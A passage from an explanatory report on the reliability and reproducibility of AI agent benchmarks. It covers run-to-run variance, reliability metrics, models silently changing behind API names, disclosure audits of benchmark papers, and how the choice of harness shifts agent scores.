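| 10 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 36 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs per system at the smallest standard deviation (σ) in the study and 51 at the largest. The formula assumes that evaluators already know σ. If they estimate it from the same five runs of each system and get 1.5, the threshold rises from 1.9 points to about 2.2.

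Repeated runs help only if evaluators report them fairly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs is on average 1.7 points above the system's true average, so a team that publishes its best run can appear to beat an equally good rival that ran once. Taking the median for each task can also distort a score. *Accelerate Bench* does this with three runs, and Hy3's reported score of 9.76% is lower than its score in any of the three rounds.

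None of these thresholds accounts for the choice of tasks. They show whether one system is better on these 500 tasks, but a buyer usually wants to know which is better at repairing software in general, and a different 500 tasks would give somewhat different scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two kinds of uncertainty and shows that their variances sum to the total variance. For a system that averages 60% on 500 tasks, the total standard deviation of a single run is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. If repeated runs on the same tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the choice of tasks contributes 1.6, because 1.5² + 1.6² is about 2.2². Averaging five runs reduces the total to 1.7 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 1.6.

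A paired comparison helps with this second kind. Evaluators give both systems the same tasks and compare their results on each one. Systems with similar scores tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so these shared results cancel out. According to *Measuring all the noises*, pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller, particularly when they have also averaged out much of the variation between runs.

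### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use repeated runs to measure reliability as a property in its own right, not just to find the margin of error of a success rate. They divide reliability into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping with changed conditions. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed. Safety is defined narrowly as limiting the harm from mistakes.

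Twelve metrics make these ideas measurable. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs |
| Consistency | types of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs' action frequencies |
| Consistency | order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that turn one run's action sequence into another's |
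| Consistency | resources | e to the power −v, where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for costs such as time and money |
| Robustness | faults | success rate with simulated tool failures, divided by the normal rate (at most 1) |
| Robustness | environment | the same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | prompt | the same ratio with reworded instructions |
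| Predictability | calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | discrimination | chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (0 or 1) |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it broke a rule |

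The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% should not get a high score.

The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested them on GAIA, which requires searching the web and working with files, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. In separate tests, the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made 20% of tool calls liable to fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a judging model checked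 for rule violations.

### A correction to the consistency metric

The formula for outcome consistency in the table is new. The earlier version divided the variance of a task's results by p̂(1 − p̂), which the team described as the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. This cannot work for pass/fail results, because the usual sample variance of K such results is always K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). The ratio is therefore K/(K − 1) for every task with mixed outcomes. With five runs it is 1.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. The formula then gives −0.25, which the software raised to 0, so the old metric in effect measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

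Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* acknowledges the mistake and attributes it to the sample-variance formula, but that explains only part of the problem. If the team had changed the variance formula and kept the same denominator, the ratio would have been exactly 1, and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The metric works now because the new denominator is 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail result can have. The score is now 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25, which equals (2p̂ − 1)², so a task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36 and a task solved in three of five scores 0.04.

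Earlier figures are still usable if read under the old formula. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the preprint, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, meaning that an agent's five runs all had the same outcome on 30% to 75% of tasks. The current leaderboard's values of 0.55 to 0.87 are not evidence of improvement, because the metric, the models and parts of the GAIA harness have all changed.

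The new formula also ties consistency to the success rate. Because (2p̂ − 1)² is a convex function, its average over tasks can't be lower than its value at the average success rate. An agent that solves 80% of attempts scores at least 0.36, and one that solves 95% scores at least 0.81, while an agent at 50% can score close to 0. A very low success rate also raises the minimum score. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails consistently. Another succeeds 50.3% of the time and scores only 0.55. Consistency comparisons are most informative between agents with similar success rates.

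### What the reliability study found

Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. The newest models they tested were clearly more accurate than older ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On τ-bench, reliability improved modestly.

Reliability improves less than accuracy across the leaderboard, but the gap is smaller when measured by how much remains to be fixed. From the lowest- to the highest-ranked agent, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But every agent already scores at least 0.84 on robustness, so a third of the overall reliability score has little room to rise. The top agent's failure rate is 70% lower than the bottom agent's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% lower. In their summary, Rabanser and colleagues note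 that a straight-line projection of the trend would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject it because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

The separate metrics are more informative than the total. All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Most handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered some agents' success rates considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

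Agents have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but they often cannot tell which attempts went wrong. On the discrimination metric, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, agents on the leaderboard score from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80% of the time, scored 0.54, so its stated confidence would give almost no help to a company that wants people to check only the doubtful cases.

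One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree about that extreme but reply that current agents are far from it. Two agents with equal success rates can still differ in how predictably they fail. If one always fails on the same kind of task, its users can route those tasks to a person, but users of an agent that fails unpredictably can't. A second objection is that consistency is sometimes undesirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. The researchers accept this and suggest that users leave out or reweight metrics that don't suit their purpose.

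The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relies on a model to judge safety. It uses only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after other researchers had found errors in the rest. If each task either always succeeds or always fails, an 80% success rate on 26 tasks has a standard error of almost 8 points, and more runs would not reduce it. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use, although temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in scores in the SWE-bench study.

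### The cost of repeated runs

Many research groups cannot afford ten runs of every system, as Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge. Their study took about 3,500 GPU-hours for the two models they hosted themselves, plus calls to Mistral's servers for Devstral-2. They argue that choosing research directions or products based on noise costs more in the long run, but they do not estimate that cost.

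The number of runs should depend on the size of the claimed difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, one run per system is enough to detect a 10-point difference, and two are enough for 5 points. A 1-point difference needs 36 runs per system, or 18,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified. A team that can't afford this can still publish its scores without claiming that one system is better.

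Smaller benchmarks also make repeated runs more practical. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 experiments on how to choose training data for agents. They tested each resulting model three times on three benchmarks with 289 tasks in total, including a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. That makes 867 attempts per model, compared with 5,000 for ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified. The repeated runs let them separate large effects from doubtful ones. Scores on the SWE-bench sample ranged from 0% to 32.3% depending on the source of the training tasks, far more than noise could plausibly explain. None of six ways of rewriting the training tasks reliably improved on leaving them unchanged. The method that did best on the SWE-bench sample beat the unchanged tasks by 3.7 points there but fell more than 3 points behind them on each of the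 other two benchmarks.

For teams that can obtain more tasks, running new ones is sometimes a better use of the budget than repeating old ones. For example, the system that averages 60% has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. If its evaluators can pay for 2,500 attempts, running 500 tasks five times each leaves a standard deviation of 1.7 points in the estimate of its general success rate. Running 2,500 different tasks of the same kind once each reduces that to 1.0 point. But estimating pass^k or outcome consistency still requires repeated runs, because a single attempt per task cannot show whether the system would succeed on the same task again.

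## Why can other researchers often not obtain the same result?

Averaging many runs removes most of the effect of chance, but the two teams' scores can still differ if the second team is unknowingly testing something different. The company hosting the model may have replaced it, a website may have changed, or the first team may have used a prompt it did not publish.

### Models that change behind a fixed name

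Most evaluators reach a model through an API, where the harness sends text and the model's name to a company's server and receives a reply. The company may later serve a different model under the same name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes this and other problems encountered during 21,730 agent runs for a public leaderboard at Princeton. For example, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version, R1-0528, on the day that version was released, but kept the old name. Evaluations from before and after that day appear to test the same model, but their scores are not comparable.

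OpenRouter is an aggregator that passes requests on to many hosting companies. With its default settings, it could send one request to a copy of a model that stored each number in 8 bits and the next to a 4-bit copy. Storing numbers in fewer bits, known as quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but can change its output. An agent makes many requests during a run, so a single trajectory could mix the two copies. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, used OpenRouter to run Llama 3.1 405B. Its footnote names only OpenRouter, so another team cannot tell from it who hosted the model or at what precision.

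Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often endpoints change. Every hour they sent each endpoint a very short prompt and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages from two periods. If ā_i⁽¹⁾ and ā_i⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n different tokens appear, the test statistic is

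S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i⁽¹⁾ − ā_i⁽²⁾|.

The test checks whether S is larger than chance would produce. It pools the replies from both periods, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. If very few random splits give an S as large as the original, the endpoint has probably changed. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

The team followed 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so even an open model is not a fixed reference point when it runs on someone else's server. This does not mean that open models change more often, because about three-quarters of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open models. At the six companies with the most frequent changes, the average endpoint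 changed between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year. If changes occur at random times at a rate of one a year, the chance of at least one within six months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

The test cannot show whether the company replaced the model, edited its hidden instructions or moved it to different processors, and some detected changes may be too small to affect a benchmark score. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model then shifts how often each one appears.

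Developers' documentation rarely lets researchers confirm which version of a model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that develop models and sell access to them. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented a name that stays tied to one version, and only two published a list of the versions that their general names currently point to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions since May 2024. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on the server was the one in the company's safety evaluation. Six also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside tests.

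A dated model name is still much better than a general one, but it may not cover everything that affects a reply. A company can change the instructions, safety filters or routing around a model without changing the model itself. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public information, so their scores measure what companies disclose rather than how often they make such changes.

### Interfaces, websites and containers that change

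When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models, it dropped an API option that many harnesses used to tell a model where to stop writing. Those harnesses broke until their developers edited them, so newer scores came from slightly different harnesses than the older ones. Kapoor and colleagues had similar trouble with LiteLLM, a software library that lets one harness call models from many companies. It identified reasoning models by a pattern in OpenAI's earlier model names, so it did not recognise GPT-5 as one. Researchers who freeze their software keep their results comparable but may be unable to call new models, while even a minor update may change how the agent behaves.

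Some interface failures look like an agent's mistakes. Companies limit how many requests a customer may send per minute, and an agent that exceeds the limit receives an error instead of a reply. If the harness neither retries the request nor reports the error, the evaluation runner records a failed task. Two laboratories with different limits on their accounts could therefore get different scores from identical software.

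Websites are harder to keep unchanged because evaluators do not control them. The skill in the working-days example downloads a list of public holidays. If the website moves that list to another address, laboratory A's agent can fail tasks it used to solve, even though every file in A's release is unchanged. New web pages can also make a task easier. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web searches, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent located the correct answer in a published copy of the dataset or in a paper. An agent tested before those pages went online could not have done this. These cases do not show how much scores drift as the web changes. To measure that, researchers would have to run one fixed system on the same live websites at regular intervals.

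Researchers who set up the same container at different times can get different software. A container starts from an image, a packaged copy of an operating system with its programs and files. Evaluators often download the image by a label such as "latest", which the maintainers can move to a different image at any time. Downloading by *digest*, an identifier calculated from the image's contents, avoids this problem because a changed image has a different digest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked eight agent benchmarks for a digest and found none.

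### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. The two reports used different harnesses, and the maintainers of the official harness had since moved its version label. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite.

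They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA. The other four introduced older benchmarks of fixed questions or short programming problems: HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP. The table shows the average scores.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Classical benchmarks |
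|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools, limits and container | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers' scores ranged from 0.20 for SWE-bench and GAIA to 0.70 for AgentBench, which earned full marks for its table of failure types. SWE-bench scored low partly because its paper tested models without an agent harness, and the audit counted the harness details as undisclosed instead of not applicable.

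The zero for cost is too harsh. The audit's tool for reading papers failed on MLE-bench and OSWorld, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored those two from their abstracts and repository pages. The full MLE-bench paper does report cost. One pass through its 75 competitions took 1,800 GPU-hours, and the leading agent used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. The audit's rules give full marks for reporting token counts, so correcting this entry would raise the agent average from 0.38 to 0.40.

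The audit also scored cost inconsistently. MBPP received full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and received zero. Leaving cost out gives averages of 0.47 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the classical ones, so most of the gap remains. Removing the harness category instead would lower the original agent average slightly, to 0.36, so the table does not support Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that this category pulls the average down.

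One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the work a pilot. The study also covers only papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how much researchers disclose when they report a new agent's score on an existing benchmark. Some researchers now report costs in detail. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes a research agent, gives an average dollar cost for each MLE-bench competition. That figure includes costs only up to the first result good enough for a medal, so a reader who took it for the cost of a complete run would underestimate that cost.

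### Why a badge does not guarantee working code

A much larger study, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025), examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that applied language models to tasks such as writing tests and repairing bugs, with or without an agent. Two of the researchers read the papers and checked the linked repositories for seven kinds of problem. They found access or licensing problems in 35.9% of the papers, missing or incomplete code in 35.5%, unclear versions in 32.2% and poorly specified software environments in 21.1%. Only 13.3% had none of the seven problems.

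Of the 477 links to code and data examined, 19 were broken or private and 64 led to incomplete or unrunnable material. Exact prompt templates were missing from 199 papers, and settings such as temperature were undocumented in 88. Missing prompts were supposed to count as a "model" problem, but only 59 papers received that label, so the published rate for this category is probably too low.

Many software engineering conferences award badges to papers whose authors share their materials. An "available" badge means the materials are in a public archive, a "functional" badge means reviewers could run them, and a "reusable" badge means they meet a higher standard of documentation and design. Only 63 of the 640 papers had a badge, 34 of them from 2025. Seven of those 34 (21%) had problems with their code, compared with 46 of that year's 135 papers without a badge (34%). Versions were unclear in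 50% of the badged papers and 39% of the others. With so few badged papers, both differences could be due to chance. Even among the 17 papers with all three badges, five had code problems and eight had unclear versions.

Siddiq and colleagues also write that over 40% of "functional" materials from 2024 and 2025 fail within months. They describe inspecting repositories but not running the code again later, so this figure needs caution. Their data show unclear versions in 11 of the 24 papers with functional badges from those years, which is a good reason to expect code to break but does not show that it has.

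### What another team would need

The easiest remedy is to publish the settings. In *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, Li and Storhaug (2026) reviewed 18 recent conference papers about agents. Every paper named its model, but only three gave the exact version. Li and Storhaug recommend that researchers always publish prompts, temperature settings and model versions.

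Their advice solves the problem of unpublished settings, provided that other people can interpret the published values. "High" reasoning effort, for example, is a poor description. LiteLLM translates it into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not reveal what its own "high" setting allows.

The record below is an invented example for laboratory A's date tasks. A template by Moghadasi and Ghaderi covers the benchmark, harness, model, cost and failures, and the record extends it with details such as permissions, network access and hardware. A "commit" identifies one saved version of a program's code.

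| Item | Laboratory A's entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Date Tasks, release 1.2, with its commit; all 100 tasks |
| Grader | tests from release 1.2, with their commit; every test must pass |
| Main model | closed model under a dated name, called through its developer's API from 2 to 6 March 2026 |
| Baseline model | open-weight model in 8-bit form, with a checksum of its files; run on A's own machines with a stated version of the serving software |
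| Sampling | temperature 1.0; up to 8,000 reasoning tokens and 16,000 output tokens per reply; random seeds for the baseline only, because the main model's API does not accept them |
| Model check | replies to 50 fixed prompts, saved before and after the evaluation |
| Harness | release 2.3, with its commit; complete system prompt, tool descriptions and skill files |
| Limits | 60 minutes and 200 steps per attempt; three retries after a rate-limit error |
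| Permissions | any command inside the container without approval; no access to files outside it |
| Network | one holiday website; copies of every page that it returned |
| Container | image digest and an archived copy of the image |
| Hardware | 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory per container; GPU type for the baseline |
| Runs | five per model on every task; none discarded |
| Main result | 78, 81, 80, 82 and 79 tasks solved; average 80 |
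| Baseline result | 51, 54, 52, 50 and 53 tasks solved; average 52 |
| Main model's failures | 100 of 500 attempts: 71 wrong repairs, 14 time limits, 9 tool errors, 6 environment errors |
| Main model's cost | 410 million input tokens at $2 per million and 6 million output tokens at $10 per million; $880 in total |
| Released files | results for each task, all 1,000 trajectories, the harness and the analysis code, each with a licence |

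The model check follows *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which sends an endpoint the same prompts at different times and tests whether the distribution of replies has changed. Before spending $880 on a full evaluation, laboratory B can send A's 50 prompts. If the replies are clearly different, B knows that the model has changed, but the check cannot restore the old one.

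### Replaying a trajectory and obtaining a new result

With A's trajectories and the files its agent produced, B can check A's work without calling the model. It can regrade the repaired code to see whether A counted its successes correctly. It can also replay a trajectory by running the recorded commands in a fresh container and comparing the new outputs with the recorded ones. If a command that used to download the holiday list now returns an error, the environment has changed.

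Replaying does not produce a new result, because the model makes no new decisions. Suppose that A's agent repairs the working-days function in half of its attempts. B could replay one successful trajectory a hundred times and see it succeed every time. To estimate the success rate, B has to call the model again and let it choose every step. The new trajectories will probably differ from A's even if nothing has changed. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) give this warning in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* to investigators who reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs.

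Researchers can also combine the two by replaying a run up to the point of an error, correcting the error and letting the agent continue. This would show whether the error caused the failure or the agent would have failed anyway. Kapoor and colleagues considered this, but it requires a saved copy of the agent and its environment at each point of failure, which was beyond their computing budget.

Li and Storhaug hope that published trajectories can sometimes replace expensive reruns of older agents. To demonstrate the idea, they took ten runs in which an agent using the model Qwen3-235B had failed to identify the code change that fixed a security flaw. They had another model compare these with runs on the same cases by agents using Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. According to the comparison, the Llama agent checked basic facts such as dates and versions before it analysed the code.

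This helps explain particular failures, but it does not show which agent is better. The sample contains only cases that the Qwen agent got wrong, so the other two were almost bound to look at least as good. Published trajectories can support a fair comparison of past performance if they cover the same tasks under the same conditions and include the successes, but they cannot show what an agent would do on a new task.

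### Fixed images and open-weight baselines

An image's digest identifies the exact image even if its label is later moved to another one. Researchers should also archive a copy in case the maintainers delete the image. A fixed image preserves the programs and files inside the container but not the websites or models that the agent contacts. It can also make interface changes harder to handle, because a harness frozen in 2025 may need repair before it can call an API from 2026.

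Saved web pages help with part of this problem, because B can give its agent the holiday list exactly as A's agent saw it. But B's agent may request a page that A's agent never opened, and A will have no copy of it. A benchmark that runs complete copies of its websites avoids this gap, but it tests agents on sites that no longer change as the real web does.

Siddiq and colleagues recommend that every study of a closed model also test at least one open-weight model. If researchers save the weights and run them on their own machines, nobody can replace or withdraw that model. Renting access from a hosting company does not give this protection, since Chauvin and colleagues detected changes in models served this way. Running the model locally can be expensive, and other researchers still need to use the same serving software and processors.

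The baseline is most valuable after a developer withdraws the closed model. If B can no longer test A's main model but runs the baseline and gets 52%, as A did, B has good evidence that it rebuilt the tasks, container and harness correctly. If the baseline scores 40%, something in the setup has changed. Even a matching score does not confirm the 80% that A reported for the main model, because A could have made a mistake that affected only the main model's runs.

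If nobody can run a model anymore, other researchers cannot obtain a new result from it, however well the original work was documented. Abraham and Bucknall point out that controls such as temperature 0 and a fixed random seed can reduce variation within one version of a model but cannot keep that version available. Other researchers can still use the surviving trajectories to see what the model did in A's runs, and they can regrade them. A new measurement would require the developer to restore access or release the weights.

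### The Reproducibility Maturity Model

Siddiq and colleagues propose replacing the pass-or-fail decision behind a badge with a scale, the Reproducibility Maturity Model, which rates a study's materials on five aspects. At level 0, important materials or details are missing. The table shows what levels 1 and 2 require. Level 3 also requires that an independent team has reproduced the study using the unmodified materials.

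| Aspect | Level 1: operational | Level 2: durable |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | some materials online, with links that may break | versioned materials in a permanent archive |
| Environment | basic installation steps | complete specification of operating system, libraries and hardware |
| Versions | some versions stated | exact versions of all data, models and software |
| Execution | runs with manual work | runs automatically from start to finish |
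| Licences | incomplete or unclear | clear permission to reuse everything |

The scale addresses the main weakness of badges, which is that code can work for a reviewer in March and fail in September because a library has changed. It doesn't remove any obstacles, but authors and reviewers can use it to see which ones remain. Siddiq and colleagues have not tested whether studies at higher levels are easier to reproduce.

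The study places 85 of its 640 papers (13.3%) at level 2, the same papers in which it found none of the seven problems. But level 2 requires a description of the hardware, and the study found only 68 papers that mentioned hardware at all, so the true share can be at most 10.6%.

The scale would need two adjustments to apply to agents. Under the level 3 checklist, another team must be able to reproduce the results "exactly", which would need to become "with stated precision", as in ACM's definition. Level 2 also requires permanent hosting for models, and a closed model meets that condition only while its developer keeps offering it. A study could therefore drop below level 2 several years after publication, even if its authors had archived everything they could share.

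## Does an agent work the same way on another platform?

Reproducing a result means keeping everything the same, but people who adopt an agent usually want to change something, because they already have a preferred model, harness or type of computer. A company may put a model into its own harness, a researcher may give one model a skill written for another, and a programmer may use Windows to run what someone else wrote on Linux. Researchers have tested all these changes and found that a change may not lower an agent's score at all or may lower it by almost half, and it is hard to predict which.

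### Moving a model to another harness

In ten-run averages from Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in nano-agent but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap far too large to be chance. The weaker Qwen3-32B did better with R2E-Gym's additional features, rising from 16.4% in nano-agent to 22.3% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 could still solve many tasks in R2E-Gym, but less reliably. It solved roughly 60% at least once in five attempts, close to its single-attempt score in nano-agent.

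The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with four harnesses, and an evaluator can switch between them by changing one setting. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for three models in all four harnesses on the same 15 retail tasks. In the tool-calling harness, the model issues structured requests. The few-shot harness adds worked examples to the prompt. The act harness has the model write each action as text, and the react harness also has it write out its reasoning before the action. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

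| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o scored 0.267 lower with the react harness than with tool-calling, a difference of four tasks out of 15. Among the three models, it tied with Sonnet for first place with act and came last with react, so its leaderboard rank would have depended on the harness. But Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once, and they warn that the noise in a single trial was about as large as the differences between harnesses. When they repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. None of the three models differed significantly between its best and worst harness. All three scored lowest with react, but if the four harnesses were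 equally good, one of them would still come last for all three models by chance about one time in 16.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a much larger experiment, in which agents ran office and household errands using simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Stripe and 32 other services. The researchers tested twelve models in a bare harness, which is little more than the basic loop, and in four harnesses that people use in practice: Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and OpenClaw. Each combination of model and harness attempted 396 tasks three times, for 71,280 attempts.

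On average, the four end-user harnesses scored 0.05 percentage points below the bare one, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions. On tasks that required asking the user for missing information, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7, and each effect kept its direction in all three runs. Yang and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and among 192 combinations of model, harness and task type, some sizeable differences will arise by chance. But reruns of the same system disagreed on 21.7% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of only about 2.7 points for a difference of this kind, so a 10-point effect is unlikely to be noise alone.

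Model rankings changed less than these effects might suggest. Yang and colleagues compared every pair of models in the bare harness and again in each of the others, and the order stayed the same in 251 of the 264 comparisons. No model moved more than two places in the overall ranking, although some moved four places on a single type of task. A test in another harness is probably reliable enough for choosing between a strong and a weak model, but it is not reliable enough for predicting how well Opus 4.6 will do in OpenHands.

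*MultiVerse* probably understates the differences between harnesses that ordinary users see. Yang and colleagues gave every harness the same tools and limit of 320 model calls, and they fixed defects before the reported runs. Hermes, for example, had been dropping an identifier that Gemini 3 models require, which led to rejected turns and empty replies. Anyone who used that version of Hermes with a Gemini 3 model would have had the same defect. The team also turned off some built-in abilities, such as running code outside the test environment, that could have made the harnesses differ more.

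Some widely quoted gaps come from very few tasks. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference on SWE-Bench Mobile, a benchmark of phone-app development, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the model solved one in OpenCode and six in Cursor. By an exact test, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time if the platform made no difference.

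### What changes when the harness changes

Harnesses differ in how they present tools and handle badly formatted requests. In τ-bench, the tool-calling harness ends the run if the model formats a request incorrectly, while the react harness lets the run continue. If the model requests several tools at once, the tool-calling harness carries out only the first request. A model that often makes parallel requests or small formatting errors will therefore score lower with the tool-calling harness than the quality of its decisions warrants.

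In *MultiVerse*, OpenClaw made the model look up tool descriptions through a command line, whereas the other harnesses supplied them all at the start. OpenClaw also gave its own guidance on searching. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls in OpenClaw looking for information that only the user had, but in the bare harness it asked the user. Yang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the command line from that of the guidance.

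A harness may also do part of the agent's job. Zhang and colleagues showed this with ComtradeBench, their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page, retries failed requests and removes duplicates. The original harness did all of this automatically, and on one task seven models submitted identical, perfect data. The team then switched to a simpler harness that left these steps to the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, four models still scored 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

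GPT-4o's failures came from starting every run with a request for page 0, when the service numbers its pages from 1. In a follow-up of 30 runs, it succeeded in the 14 where it tried another page number and failed in the 16 where it kept repeating the request. The original harness chose the page numbers itself, so this weakness had never affected the score.

Harnesses differ in how they handle long tasks that fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. As configured for *MultiVerse*, Hermes summarised the conversation when it filled 85% of the window, OpenHands did so after 240 events, and OpenCode and OpenClaw waited until the window overflowed. The bare harness never summarised, so an overflow ended the attempt. Such differences can matter a good deal when the context limit is tight. Gertler and colleagues cite a test under such a limit, in which one package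 of harness changes raised the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. But summarising can't explain Devstral-2's gap, because nano-agent and R2E-Gym both keep the whole conversation.

The results from Bjarnason and colleagues only partly support a common explanation for such gaps, that a model learns to work in the particular harness used to train it. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training in R2E-Gym, and none of the three models was trained in nano-agent. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 4.0 points in nano-agent but trailed it by 3.1 points in R2E-Gym. At its recommended temperature, it scored only 3 points lower in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. If the extra training had taught it only how to work in R2E-Gym, the benefit should have disappeared in nano-agent. Devstral-2 also did best in nano-agent, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain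 its low score in R2E-Gym.

Ordinary settings differ too. Claude Code stops a shell command after 120 seconds by default, so a three-minute test suite would fail there but pass in a harness with a longer limit. In *MultiVerse*, the bare harness placed a task's special instructions in the system prompt, while the end-user harnesses placed them in the user's first message, which models generally treat as less authoritative. OpenCode and OpenClaw also limited each reply to 32,000 tokens, a quarter of what some models could use elsewhere, but Yang and colleagues found no replies cut short by this limit.

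### Moving a skill to another model or host

Skills look easy to move between platforms because they are only folders of files. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research tasks such as designing experiments and analysing gene activity. Each folder contains a SKILL.md file, which starts with a header of up to six fields, including the skill's name, its description and the tools it may use, followed by the instructions. Many folders also contain scripts and reference documents. The harness that runs a skill, known as its *host*, shows the model only the names and descriptions until a task seems to need the full instructions.

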